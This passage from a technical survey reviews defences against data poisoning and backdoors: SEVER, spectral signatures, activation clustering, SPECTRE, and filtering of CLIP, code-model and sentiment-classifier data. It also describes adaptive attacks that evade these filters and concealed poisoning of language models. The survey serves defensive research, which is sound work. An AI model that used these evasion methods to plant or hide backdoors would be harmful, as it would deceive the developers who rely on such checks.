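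The encoder made a large difference, and Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with ResNet-50 even if the final model will use another encoder. When poison is this rare, a filter with a very high AUC can still have low precision. For the patch attack on ResNet-50, a filter with a false positive rate of 0.25% would remove about 5,700 clean pairs along with about 220 poisoned ones, so fewer than 4% of the removed pairs would be poisoned.

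That may be acceptable for web data. Huang and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring 10% of the pairs, using a variant of SLOF that also adjusts for local intrinsic dimension, and retrained the ResNet-50 model. Before the deletion, the success rates of nine attacks ranged from 67% to 100%. Afterwards, the rate was 0.6% or less for seven of them, 9.6% for the photo filter attack, and 15% for the attack with several triggers and several targets. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image test, hardly changed, but it was only about 17% to begin with, so it may not be a good measure of the deleted examples' value.

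The scoring took about 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors, compared with 4.1 and 11.2 hours for two earlier methods of finding backdoor examples. These times exclude training the first CLIP model, which took about 100 processor-hours. The defender has to train once on the poisoned data to get the embeddings and then again on the filtered data.

Huang and colleagues also raised the poisoning rate for the patch attack. With k = 16, SLOF's AUC was still 99.9% at 5% poison, where a batch contains about 100 poisoned pairs. Scarcity of poisoned neighbours therefore can't fully explain this result, and the region around the poison must be sparse. At 10% poison, the AUC fell to 63%, but increasing k to 256 brought it back to nearly 100%. A defender who does not know the poisoning rate might prefer a larger k, since the results at low rates changed little between k = 16 and k = 256.

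They also tested an attacker who knew about the defence and trained CLIP to give poisoned images low SLOF scores. Detection did not get worse. But an attacker who only supplies data cannot control the training in this way, so the test does not show whether carefully chosen poisoned examples could defeat the filter.

When Huang and colleagues scored the original CC3M, the top-ranked images included placeholders for missing pictures and many near-identical pictures of birthday cakes with the same caption. The cake pictures appeared 798 times, making up about 0.03% of the data. The researchers reconstructed a trigger from these pictures that made their own model choose the cake caption for 92% of test images, so they regard the pictures as an unintentional backdoor. A harmless group of similar size could also score highly if it lay in a sparse region, because a random batch would usually contain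 at most a few of its members.

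## Can filtering protect the trained model and not only the average?

Most training examples pair an input with a label or other target answer, and an attacker can change the answer without changing the input. If an attacker labels ordinary business emails as spam, the emails' vectors stay the same, so the mean and covariance matrix of the inputs don't change. But a classifier trained on enough of these emails will start to block legitimate mail.

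Linear regression shows how much damage ordinary-looking inputs can do. Suppose each point x in the 1,000-dimensional example comes with a number y to predict, and for clean points y = w\*·x plus noise with variance 1. The attacker picks a direction v. Half of the 1,000 poisoned inputs lie at 3 along v, with y 3 too high, and the other half lie at −3, with y 3 too low. The two halves cancel in the mean of the inputs and raise the variance along v only to 1.08, below the 1.21 that clean data reaches by chance. About 270 clean points lie as far out along v, and about 270 have as much noise in y. But both halves push the fitted coefficient along v upward, so ordinary least squares overestimates it by about 0.08, some 25 times the usual sampling error of a single coefficient.

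### The gradient as a pull on the model

Training adjusts a model's parameters w, the numbers it learns, to reduce the average loss. The gradient of an example's loss is a vector that gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Each example pulls the parameters in the direction opposite to its gradient, with a strength equal to the gradient's length, and training stops roughly where these pulls cancel.

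For the squared loss ½(w·x − y)², the gradient is

(w·x − y) x,

the prediction error times the input. At the correct parameters, every poisoned example above pulls along v with strength 3 × 3 = 9, whichever half it belongs to. The inputs lay on both sides of the mean, but the gradients lie together on one side. At the fitted parameters, they raise the variance of the gradients along v to about 1.7. Clean gradients alone would reach about 1.4 by chance, so the poison stands out, and only about ten clean examples would score as high as the poisoned ones.

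### How SEVER works

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Sever*, applied spectral filtering to these gradients. Their algorithm, SEVER, works with any training procedure that minimises an average loss:

1. Train the model in the usual way on all the remaining examples.
2. Compute the gradient of each example's loss at the fitted parameters.
3. Subtract the average gradient from each one, put the results in a matrix with one row per example, and find its top singular vector, which is the top eigenvector of the gradients' covariance matrix.
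4. Score each example along that direction, as the spectral filter does.
5. If the scores are low enough overall, stop and keep the model. Otherwise, draw a random cut-off between zero and the highest score, remove every example that reaches it, and return to step 1 to refit.

A defender could instead run a filter at every step of training. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that few of these runs removed anything, and each takes more computation than an ordinary training step. SEVER therefore filters only after the model has converged.

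The guarantee requires a set of at least (1 − ε)n good examples that meets two conditions at every setting of the parameters. The variance of their gradients must be at most σ² in every direction, and their average gradient must lie within σ√ε of the true gradient, which is the average over the whole clean distribution. With probability at least 9/10, SEVER then returns parameters at which small changes can reduce the true loss only slowly. The rate is of order σ√ε, plus any error the training procedure leaves, and does not include the number of dimensions. The argument resembles the certificate lemma. Training makes the average gradient of the remaining data nearly zero, and once the filter stops, that average must be close to the true gradient, so the true gradient is also small.

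If the loss is convex, a nearly zero gradient also means the loss is near its minimum. The bounds can still be weak. For the losses used in SVMs and logistic regression, the excess loss is of order ε^(1/4), or 0.32 at 1% contamination. For linear regression, the error is of order √ε, but the theorem requires about d⁵/ε² examples, which is 10¹⁹ in the 1,000-dimensional example.

### Drug data and spam

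In experiments, SEVER worked with far less data than that. Diakonikolas and colleagues predicted the activity of drug compounds from 3,084 training examples with 410 features. They designed poison that pushes the model toward predicting zero for everything. They also trained a spam classifier on the Enron emails, with 5,116 features, and generated the poison with the attack algorithm of Koh, Steinhardt and Liang. They compared SEVER with baselines that included using no defence and filtering by distance from the mean, by loss and by gradient length.

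| test | poison, as a share of clean data | error without poison | baselines | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drug activity (mean squared error) | 10% | 1.23 | 1.51 to 2.33 | 1.42 |
| Enron spam (share misclassified) | 1% | 3% | 13.4% to 20.5% | 7.3% |

The Enron figures are each method's worst result across 96 attack settings. In the regression tests, most baselines did worse than no defence because they mainly deleted good data, which gave the remaining poison more influence. The filter based on gradient length was one of these baselines, so SEVER's advantage came from looking for gradients that point the same way.

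With 3% poison on Enron, SEVER's error stayed at or below 7% for 42 of 48 attacks, but the other six raised it to as much as 13.5%. In those six, the first model classified some of the poisoned emails the way the attacker had labelled them. An SVM's loss is zero for an example that it fits with enough margin, so these emails had no gradient and a score near zero. Once SEVER had removed other poisoned emails and refitted the model, the new model no longer matched the attacker's labels for these emails, and their scores rose. The experiments had stopped after two rounds, and a third round brought the error for all six attacks down to 7.4% or less.

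SEVER also has the weakness that ordinary spectral filters showed on real embeddings. It assumes that clean gradients have no direction of very high variance, but Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real data often has a few such directions.

### Reaching the best possible rate

Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization*, asked how well any method can do when the average loss over the clean distribution is convex. Their algorithm's excess loss is of order

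Dσ(√ε + √(d/n)),

up to logarithmic factors, where D is the diameter of the permitted parameter region. They proved that no method can improve on this order. In the 1,000-dimensional example, both terms in the brackets are 0.1.

SEVER has the same √ε term but may need much more data to reach it. Its proof requires one set of good examples that works for every setting of the parameters. After correcting an error in the original calculation, Gao and colleagues put the requirement at about

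dL²/(εσ²) + dL⁴/σ⁴

examples, where L limits how far any single example's gradient can be from the average. If clean gradients have variance σ² in each of 1,000 directions, their typical length is 31.6σ, so L must be at least that large. The formula then gives about a billion examples. For losses with unbounded gradients, L is infinite and the guarantee never applies.

The new algorithm needs only about d/ε examples, or 100,000. It covers the parameter region with a fine net of points. At each training step, it finds the net point nearest the current parameters, estimates the average gradient there with a robust filter, and uses that estimate to update the parameters. The set of good examples may differ from one net point to the next, so the defender gets a trained model but no single cleaned dataset to reuse. Gao and colleagues still assume that clean gradients have bounded variance, and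 that the average loss over the clean distribution is smooth or at least has a bounded slope.

### Filtering inputs and limiting the effect of labels

Filtering the inputs can be enough if the training loss limits the effect of wrong answers. In *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, Pensia, Jog and Loh (2021) run a spectral filter on the inputs and then use Huber regression, which caps the effect of large prediction errors. Neither step is enough alone. Without the filter, a single example with an extreme input and a wrong answer can shift the Huber regression estimate by any amount. In the regression example above, a cap of 1 would reduce each poisoned example's pull from 9 to 3. It would also weaken the clean examples' pull, and the coefficient's error would fall by about half, from 0.08 to 0.04.

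For Gaussian inputs with known covariance, the combined method's error from the poison is of order ε√log(1/ε), the same as for estimating the mean. If the covariance is unknown but the variance in every direction is between 1/2 and 2, the error rises to order √ε. Pensia and colleagues also assume bounded fourth moments and noise that is independent of the inputs.

A related result in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) needs no assumption about the labels. If the clean inputs have bounded covariance, they remain stable when each is multiplied by a different number within a fixed limit. In many linear models, an example's gradient is its input times such a number, so the defender can estimate the average gradient robustly at every step of training.

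### Classification when the attacker changes inputs and labels

Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, applied a similar approach to classification. A spectral filter checks the squared distance along a line, which is a polynomial of degree two. Their filter also checks polynomials of higher degree. It looks for a polynomial that is small on average over a reference sample of clean inputs but has a large total over the training set. It then removes the training points where the polynomial is largest, using a cut-off that few reference points would exceed, and repeats the search.

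The defender then fits a polynomial to the labels by minimising the average absolute error, and uses it to classify new inputs. A wrong label on an ordinary input does limited harm, because the polynomial that fits the clean data has a moderate value there. On an extreme input, its value could be enormous, and that one example could outweigh thousands of others. Few such inputs remain after filtering. Under strong contamination, the classifier's error on clean data is at most 2ε plus a small amount, or a little over 2% at 1% contamination.

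Klivans and colleagues assume that the clean inputs come from a known distribution on which polynomials rarely take extreme values. Gaussian inputs and vectors of independent random signs both qualify. Some such assumption seems unavoidable, since there is strong evidence that learning even a linear classifier from noisy data is computationally hard when the inputs can follow any distribution. The data requirement is high in practice. For polynomials of degree two, the proof requires a reference sample that grows with d⁴, which is a trillion points in 1,000 dimensions, ignoring constant factors.

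They also allow the attacker to add more than half of the training set. If the whole set is Q times as large as its clean part, their bound on the error is Q times the best error that any classifier in the class achieves on the whole set. With equal amounts of clean and added data, a best error of 10% gives a bound of 20%. If the added half completely contradicts the clean half, the best error is 50% and the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. They prove that no method can guarantee less than half of this bound.

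The 2ε limit for strong contamination applies only to classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) showed that randomised classifiers can do better. Suppose one input makes up 2% of the clean data, and an attacker with 1% contamination flips the label on half of its copies. The defender sees an even split. Always giving the same label risks an error of 2%, but choosing the label by coin toss gives an error of 1% whichever label was right. In general, the best possible error is 1.5ε, or ε if the defender knows the distribution of the clean inputs or has a large trusted sample of them without labels. No one has found an efficient algorithm for that last case.

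Efficient methods with weaker assumptions often have much weaker bounds. In *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) learn a linear classifier when the clean inputs are vectors of independent random signs. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time, and its error bound is a power of the contamination rate ε. When the attacker corrupts only labels, the exponent they worked out is 1/25. At 1% contamination, this gives a bound of 0.83, which is worse than random guessing, although they think the exponent could be improved.

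Checking only the variance also limits how much poison a defender can tolerate. *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* (2026) proves such a limit for one method of learning linear classifiers. The proof uses "cloaked" points that the attacker adds. Tests of degree 2t raise the limit, which is proportional to (b/t)^(2t/(2t−1)), where b depends on the clean data. If b is 0.1, going from degree two to degree four raises this expression from 1% to about 1.8%.

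All these filters use only the inputs. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer filter that weights its polynomials by the classifier's output, so what it rejects can also depend on the model's predictions. The paper uses this filter to reject test inputs that do not resemble the training data. Nobody has yet shown that it removes poisoned training data.

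### Backdoors and spare capacity

A guarantee about the error on clean data does not rule out a backdoor, because clean data contains no triggered inputs. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, study when a backdoor is possible. They consider two classes and a set of permitted triggers that never change an input's true class. The attacker takes examples of one class, adds a trigger and labels them as the other class.

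They define a problem's memorization capacity as the number of separate sets of inputs to which a model can give arbitrary labels without changing its answers on clean data. In their framework, a successful backdoor exists if and only if the capacity for triggered inputs is at least one. Suppose the clean points vary in only 50 of 1,000 dimensions. A linear classifier's weights in the other 950 have no effect on clean inputs, so an attacker can use any of those directions as a trigger, and the capacity is at least 950. The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the complexity of the model but not on the amount of clean data, so their share of a large enough training set can be arbitrarily small.

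Manoj and Blum then compared two defences, filtering the training set and training a model to resist every permitted trigger. They measured both by the robust loss, which counts an example as an error if any permitted trigger makes the model misclassify it. Robust training exposes the poison because it requires the model to classify a clean spam email as spam even when the trigger is added, while the poisoned emails are spam with the trigger, labelled as legitimate. With enough poison, no model can satisfy both requirements, and the robust loss stays high. In a test on handwritten digits, the robust loss rose with the share of poison.

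They proved that solving either problem also solves the other:

- If a filter keeps nearly all the clean data, and some model has a low robust loss on what remains, training for low robust loss gives a model that resists the triggers. This holds with up to one third of the data poisoned.
- If a training method already produces such a model, the defender can use it to build a filter, since the model will disagree with the poisoned labels. This holds with up to one sixth poisoned, and the training method must tolerate twice the contamination that the filter will face.

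The proofs require enough clean data, a class of models that is not too complex, and a defender who knows the set of permitted triggers. The last condition is plausible for small changes to an image but much harder to meet for text, where a trigger could be any phrase. The equivalence does not make either task easy, since minimising the robust loss may be computationally intractable. Manoj and Blum left open the search for problems where both filtering and robust training are efficient.

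### Why deep networks fall outside the guarantees

SEVER's main theorem does not require a convex loss, so in principle it covers neural networks. But without convexity, it guarantees only that SEVER finds parameters where small changes barely reduce the true loss. A backdoored network that performs perfectly on clean data meets this condition, so SEVER could return one without violating the theorem.

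Large networks also make the hidden emails from the Enron test a more serious problem. In that test, removing some of the poison left the linear classifier unable to fit all the rest, so later rounds exposed it. A network with enough capacity can fit every clean and every poisoned example at once. All the gradients are then close to zero, and removing some poisoned examples may not make the network misclassify the others. A defender could compute the gradients earlier in training, before the network fits the poison, but SEVER's guarantee applies only after training has settled.

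The amount of data these theorems require is a further obstacle. The dimension d is the number of entries in the gradient, which for a network equals the number of parameters. With a billion parameters and 1% contamination, even the optimal sample size, about d/ε, is 100 billion examples, so any evidence that gradient-based filters work for language models has to come from experiments.

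## Does a backdoor show in a model's own representations?

A network that has learned a backdoor may fit every poisoned example perfectly, which leaves SEVER with no gradients to compare. But the network still has to distinguish triggered inputs from ordinary ones to produce different outputs for them. It does this in its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for the poison in the vectors these layers produce. They also found that robust training methods, including SEVER, did not reliably detect the poisoned images in their backdoor attacks.

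### Spectral signatures

The method has six steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, run all the examples with that label through the network and record their vectors at a late hidden layer.
3. Subtract the class's average vector from each one and find the top singular vector of the result.
4. Score each example by its squared projection onto that direction.
5. From each class, delete the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects.
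6. Train a new network from scratch on what remains.

Steps 3 to 5 amount to one round of spectral filtering. This round has no variance threshold, so the defender's guess about the amount of poison determines how much data the filter deletes.

Checking each class separately makes the poison easier to find. An attacker who wants triggered planes classified as birds has to label the poisoned images as birds. CIFAR-10 has ten classes with 5,000 training images each, so 250 poisoned images are only 0.5% of the whole training set but almost 5% of the bird class. Differences between classes also no longer add to the variance. But the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so the method deletes examples from all ten. In this case it would delete 3,750 images, of which at most 250, or 6.7%, could be poisoned.

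Tran and colleagues give a condition under which the top singular vector separates the two groups. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and let σ² be a limit on the variance of both the clean and the poisoned vectors in every direction. The condition is

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where the left side is the squared distance between the two groups' means. There is then a cut-off that fewer than a fraction ε of the clean points exceed and that fewer than a fraction ε of the poisoned points fall below. The constant 6 is not meant to be the best possible.

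In the 1,000-dimensional example, with σ² = 1 and ε = 1%, the means have to be at least √600, or about 24.5, apart. Poison at distance 31.6 meets this condition, but poison at distance 10 does not, even though a spectral filter would find it easily in Gaussian data. The condition is stricter because it has to work for any clean data with limited variance.

### Why the pixels are not enough

One of the triggers was a single coloured pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of 32 × 32 pixels. If the values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel moves the image by a squared distance of at most 3. With 250 poisoned images in a class of 5,000 clean ones, the condition requires a squared distance of 126σ². The pixel alone could satisfy it only if the images' variance were below 0.024 in every direction.

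Brightness alone produces far more variance than that. If average brightness varies across the bird pictures with a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance in that direction is 3,072 × 0.1², or about 31. The poisoned images also show planes rather than birds, but Tran and colleagues could not detect the poison by applying their method to the pixels.

The backdoor shows in the hidden layers because the network has to label a plane as a bird based on one pixel. That pixel predicts the label very well in the training images, so training amplifies its effect on the hidden vectors. In two of the attacks, adding the poison raised the top singular value of the class's vectors by 35% and 85%. The vectors' lengths were much less informative because they overlapped substantially between clean and poisoned images, as we would expect given that distance filters fail in high dimensions.

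The main results cover eight attacks, each run with 250 and with 500 poisoned images. Before filtering, the attack success rate was between 74% and 99.9%. In all 16 runs, filtering and retraining brought it within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92% to 94%. The worst run left 57 of 250 poisoned images in the training set, but the attack success rate fell from 74% to 2%.

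Tran and colleagues also tested whether natural variety within a class would hide the poisoned images. They merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", then added either car images with the trigger labelled as pets or pet images with the trigger labelled as cars. The filter left at most six poisoned images in any run. The difference between cats and dogs evidently produced less variance in the hidden vectors than the backdoor did.

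### Activation clustering

Another early method looks for two groups instead of one direction. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) also train a network on the suspect data and collect the vectors from its last hidden layer, class by class. They reduce each vector to ten dimensions and run 2-means, which divides the points into two clusters to minimize the squared distances within each cluster.

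Because 2-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, the defender has to decide whether one of them is poison. The clusters' relative sizes help, since the clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while a class with 15% poison split 85 to 15. A more reliable test is to train another network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the removed examples. It mostly gives clean examples the label they already had, and poisoned ones the label of the class they came from.

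Chen and colleagues tested this on text as well as images. They added a made-up signature to positive film reviews, labelled them as negative, and mixed them into the negative class so that they formed 10% of it. Clustering the model's representations separated the poisoned reviews from the clean ones perfectly. The results were equally good for traffic signs and almost as good for handwritten digits, where clustering the raw pixels was only 59% accurate.

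These attacks used a lot of poison (at least 10% of the target class) and fairly conspicuous triggers. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clean and poisoned vectors do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in CIFAR-10.

### When clean data varies more than the poison

Both methods can miss a well-separated group of poisoned points if the clean vectors vary more in some other direction. In the version of the 1,000-dimensional example where the clean variance is 50 along one direction v and about 0.95 along each of the other 999, suppose the 1,000 poisoned points lie at distance 31.6 along a direction w perpendicular to v. They raise the variance along w to only 10.8, so the top singular vector is still v, where the poisoned points score almost zero. The spectral signature method would delete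 1,500 clean points from the two ends of the cloud and none of the poisoned ones.

Clustering fails in the same way here. Splitting the clean cloud in half across v reduces the average squared distance within clusters by about 32, while separating the poison reduces it by only 9.9. The best division into two clusters therefore leaves the poison mixed with clean points.

Whitening with the clean covariance would make w the top direction. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that backdoors in real networks are often hidden in such low-variance directions. Their method, also called SPECTRE, estimates the clean covariance from the poisoned data.

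The estimate is difficult because the hidden vectors have 4,096 entries and each class has only about 5,000 images. Robust covariance estimation needs about d²/ε² points, and d² alone is nearly 17 million. SPECTRE therefore works in fewer dimensions:

1. Project the vectors of the suspect class onto their top k singular vectors.
2. Robustly estimate the mean and covariance of the clean points in those k dimensions.
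3. Whiten all the points with these estimates.
4. Give each point a quantum entropy score, which weighs several directions of high variance together.
5. Delete the highest-scoring points, again 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned ones, and retrain.

No single value of k worked for every attack, since one required k to be at most 55 and another required at least 85. If k is too small, the projection may discard the direction that contains the poison. If k is too large, the projection includes directions in which the clean data has heavy tails, which distort the covariance estimate.

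Hayase and colleagues choose k by trying many values. For each one, they run the filter, compute the covariance of the points it keeps, whiten the whole class with that covariance, and average the quantum entropy scores. If the filter has removed the poison, the covariance describes only clean points, and the poisoned ones get extreme scores that raise the average. They choose the k with the highest average score, which caught a mean of 98.2% of the poison, compared with 98.6% for the best possible k. Comparing the average scores across classes also identified the class the attacker targeted in every attack with a success rate above 33%, so the defender does not have to delete images from the other nine.

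### How little poison each method can find

Hayase and colleagues added truck images containing a single-pixel trigger and labelled as deer to the 5,000 clean deer images in CIFAR-10. The table compares SPECTRE with spectral signatures.

| poisoned images | attack success, no defence | caught by spectral signatures | attack success afterwards | caught by SPECTRE | attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
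| 500 | 94% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0% |
| 250 | 89% | 103 | 88% | 249 | 0.1% |
| 125 | 63% | 0 | 83% | 122 | 0% |

Spectral signatures worked with 500 poisoned images but failed with 250 and 125. With 125, the filter removed only clean deer, and the attack succeeded more often than with no defence. Hayase and colleagues attribute this to the loss of clean data, but the filter removed only about 4% of the deer, so chance differences between training runs may have contributed. Activation clustering did worse, catching 375, 54 and 11 poisoned images respectively, even though the defender knew which cluster contained more poison.

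The choice of classes and trigger probably explains why the plain method failed with 250 poisoned images, while Tran and colleagues caught at least 193 of 250 in each of their main attacks. Hayase and colleagues repeated the single-pixel attack on nine other pairs of classes. With 125 poisoned images, spectral signatures caught 94 in one pair and at most 15 in each of the others. SPECTRE caught at least 118 in all nine.

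Each part of SPECTRE contributed to these results. In a comparison with 125 poisoned images in the truck and deer attack, quantum entropy scoring without whitening caught none. Whitening with the ordinary covariance of the poisoned data caught 51, and whitening with the robust estimate caught 124. The scoring method mattered more when there was more poison. With 500 poisoned images, scoring the whitened points along the top eigenvector alone missed 118, while quantum entropy scoring missed none.

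SPECTRE did less well when the attacker varied the trigger across poisoned images, which spreads the poison over several directions. With three variants and 125 poisoned images, it caught at most one image in each of three of the nine class pairs. In an attack on planes and trucks with 500 poisoned images, it caught 374, but the remaining 126 were enough for a 58% success rate. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in these cases the network merges clean and poisoned images at a layer before the one they take the vectors from.

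### Correctly labelled poison with a hidden trigger

In most of these attacks, a person looking at the poisoned images would notice wrong labels, such as a truck labelled as a deer. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, studied poisoned images that have correct labels and show no trigger. As in a feature collision attack, they look like the target class, but the network represents them somewhat like triggered images from another class. The attacker reveals the trigger only when attacking the trained model.

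Saha and colleagues tested spectral signatures on ten pairs of classes from ImageNet. In each pair, the target class had 800 clean images and 100 poisoned ones, and the filter removed 135 of these 900. It caught no poisoned images in eight of the pairs, 8 images in another and 55 in the last. Removing 135 images at random would catch 15 on average, so the filter did worse than chance in nine of the ten pairs, even though the defender knew which class was the target.

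They attribute the failure to the small separation between clean and poisoned vectors. Their training method may also have contributed. They took a network pretrained on other images and trained only its final layer, so the hidden layers never learned from the poison and could not have learned to amplify the trigger. Developers often train models this way when they have little data of their own.

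### Attackers who aim to remove the separation

Chen and colleagues thought their defence would be hard to evade. An attacker would have to make the poisoned examples resemble the target class in the network's hidden layers, without controlling the network's design or training. Earlier attacks had achieved this only by controlling the training.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, showed that an attacker can do much of this with training data alone. They designed two attacks that discourage the network from giving the trigger much weight in its hidden vectors. They compared the two with six ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10, usually using 150 examples that taught the backdoor. The table shows the percentage of those examples that each defence caught.

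| defence | six ordinary attacks | first adaptive attack | second adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| spectral signatures | 54% to 98% | 13% | 10% |
| activation clustering | 0% to 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96% to 100% | 7% | 0% |

Even after filtering with SPECTRE and retraining, the two adaptive attacks succeeded on 69% and 95% of triggered images, compared with 77% and 98% without a defence. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed, so a routine test would not have revealed the backdoor.

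The attacks have limits. When Qi and colleagues used 1,000 poisoned images to teach the backdoor, the defences caught many more of them. The separation condition suggests one reason. In a class with 5,000 clean images, 150 poisoned ones need a squared distance of about 206σ² to meet it, but 1,000 need only 36σ². More triggered images also make the trigger a stronger clue, so the network gives it more weight. The first adaptive attack also succeeded less often than the ordinary attack it was based on, 77% of the time compared with 89%.

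Qi and colleagues used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to find the flat boundary that best separated them from the clean images. The two groups still differed, though much less than in ordinary attacks. A defender who doesn't know which images are poisoned may not be able to find this boundary. Qi and colleagues left open whether an attacker who controls only the data can make the two groups completely indistinguishable.

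*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) accepts that these defences work against a broad range of attacks and that an attacker who knows about them can evade them. It argues that every backdoor defence has to assume something about the data or the attack, because finding backdoor examples is otherwise not a well-defined task. Separation in the hidden layers is one such assumption. Others concern the trigger's size or the backdoor's effect on the model's behaviour. An assumption about behaviour has the advantage of not depending on how the network represents the trigger.

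### Settings for models that read code

Researchers first developed spectral signatures for image classifiers and later applied them to language models for code. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual settings suit these models. The models they studied wrote short descriptions of Python functions. The backdoor made a model describe any function containing the trigger as one that loads safely from disk.

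Le and colleagues tested three kinds of trigger, all of which leave the function's behaviour unchanged. A fixed trigger is always the same piece of code, a grammatical trigger is generated at random from a set of rules, and an adaptive trigger depends on the surrounding code. For each kind, poisoned examples made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the data, and every attack always succeeded without a defence. They then varied the number of top singular vectors the filter uses, the model that supplies the hidden vectors, and the share of the data the filter deletes.

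The usual practice for code is to use ten singular vectors and delete 1.5 times the expected share of poison. Other settings gave a lower attack success rate in five of the nine cases:

| trigger | poisoned share | attack success, usual settings | attack success, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | 5% | 98% | 28% |
| fixed | 10% | 100% | 42% |
| grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99% |
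| adaptive | 10% | 39% | 14% |

In the other four cases, both choices reduced the attack success rate to zero.

The number of singular vectors mattered most when there was little poison. At a 1% poisoning rate, the average attack success rate was 98% with three or fewer vectors and 11% with ten or more. This fits the variance argument, since a small amount of poison adds little variance and its direction may not be among the top three. Le and colleagues recommend fewer vectors for higher poisoning rates, but the evidence is weak. At 5% and 10%, the averages differed by about six and two percentage points, well within the margins of error.

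Deleting 15% of the data instead of 10% lowered the average attack success rate from 78% to 67%. Of the two models that supplied the hidden vectors, CodeBERT did better against fixed and grammatical triggers, and CodeT5 did better against adaptive ones. With CodeBERT, the poisoned functions that the filter missed were longer on average than those it caught, but with CodeT5 they were shorter. Code length seems to affect the hidden vectors enough to interfere with detection.

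A real defender would have trouble finding the best settings, because Le and colleagues identified them by measuring the attack success rate with the trigger. They looked for a measure that was easier to compute. Recall was a poor guide, with a rank correlation of 0.31 with the defence's success, while the share of the remaining data that was clean had a correlation of 0.76. Researchers who planted the poison themselves can calculate that share, but a defender who could do so would already know which examples to delete.

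A smaller test on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, used 1% poison and increased the number of singular vectors from 10 to 50. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 50% for the grammatical trigger and from 25% to 12.5% for the adaptive one, but stayed at 100% for the fixed one. All these figures are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that the test had very few triggered inputs.

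### Training the suspect model first

Like the local density filter for CLIP, all these methods require one training run on the suspect data and another on what remains. Chen and colleagues' method for testing a suspect cluster requires an additional run. To repair a digit classifier with less training, they gave the poisoned examples their correct labels and continued training on those alone. This took 14 passes through the relabelled examples, compared with 80 passes through the full dataset to train from scratch.

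Measuring the attack success rate for each setting requires training a new model, so trying several settings multiplies the computation. The main experiments by Le and colleagues took 1,260 hours on Nvidia A100 processors, although the models were small by current standards.

A defender could save money by taking the hidden vectors from a smaller model trained on the same data. This works only if the smaller model also learns the backdoor and represents the trigger strongly enough for detection. An existing encoder that was never trained on the suspect data would be even cheaper, but nothing in its training would make it represent the attacker's trigger strongly.

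## How well does outlier removal work on text for language models?

Spectral signatures and similar methods search each class of images separately, which makes the poison easier to find. Text for language models usually has no such classes. In pretraining, the target is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and in fine-tuning, each prompt comes with an answer that can be any text. The defender therefore has to search the whole dataset at once and decide how large a piece of text to score and which numbers should represent it.

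### What to score, and how to represent it

Scoring each document once is the obvious approach for web text because it takes little compute, but it can miss a short piece of poison in a long document. If a document's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors, and 20 of its 1,000 tokens are poisoned, the poison moves the vector by only 2% of the distance between poisoned and ordinary tokens.

In fine-tuning, the unit scored is usually one example, a prompt with its answer. The defender can score the two together or separately, which helps if an ordinary prompt has a strange answer. Scoring spans, which are short runs of tokens, lets the defender discard the suspicious part of a text and keep the rest, but it creates many more chances for false alarms. A set of 100,000 documents with 1,000 tokens each contains 25 million non-overlapping four-token spans, so a false positive rate of 0.1%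 would mark about 25,000 harmless ones.

A separate encoder can produce vectors before anyone trains on the suspect data, but these vectors are often anisotropic and may barely reflect the trigger. The hidden states of a model trained on the data are more likely to reflect it, but obtaining them requires a training run.

Gradients depend on the answer as well as the prompt. The defender can compute them before fine-tuning starts, when the model has not yet fitted the poison, which avoids the vanishing gradients that limited SEVER. This takes one backward pass (the calculation that produces a gradient) per example. The simplest option is to score each text by the probability that an existing language model gives it. This needs no training, but it can only find poison that reads oddly.

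### Perplexity and distance in a sentiment dataset

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, tested two ways of finding poison in a set of film reviews. Their attack made a classifier treat any sentence containing a chosen phrase, such as the film title "James Bond: No Time to Die", as positive. They started with negative sentences about the film and labelled them positive. Then they replaced one token at a time, choosing tokens that would push a model trained on the sentence toward the wrong answer, until none of the title remained and a defender could no longer find the poison by searching for it. One result was "the problem is that j youth delicious; a stagger to extent lacks focus".

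With 50 of these examples in the training set, the classifier labeled 49% of negative test sentences about the film as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

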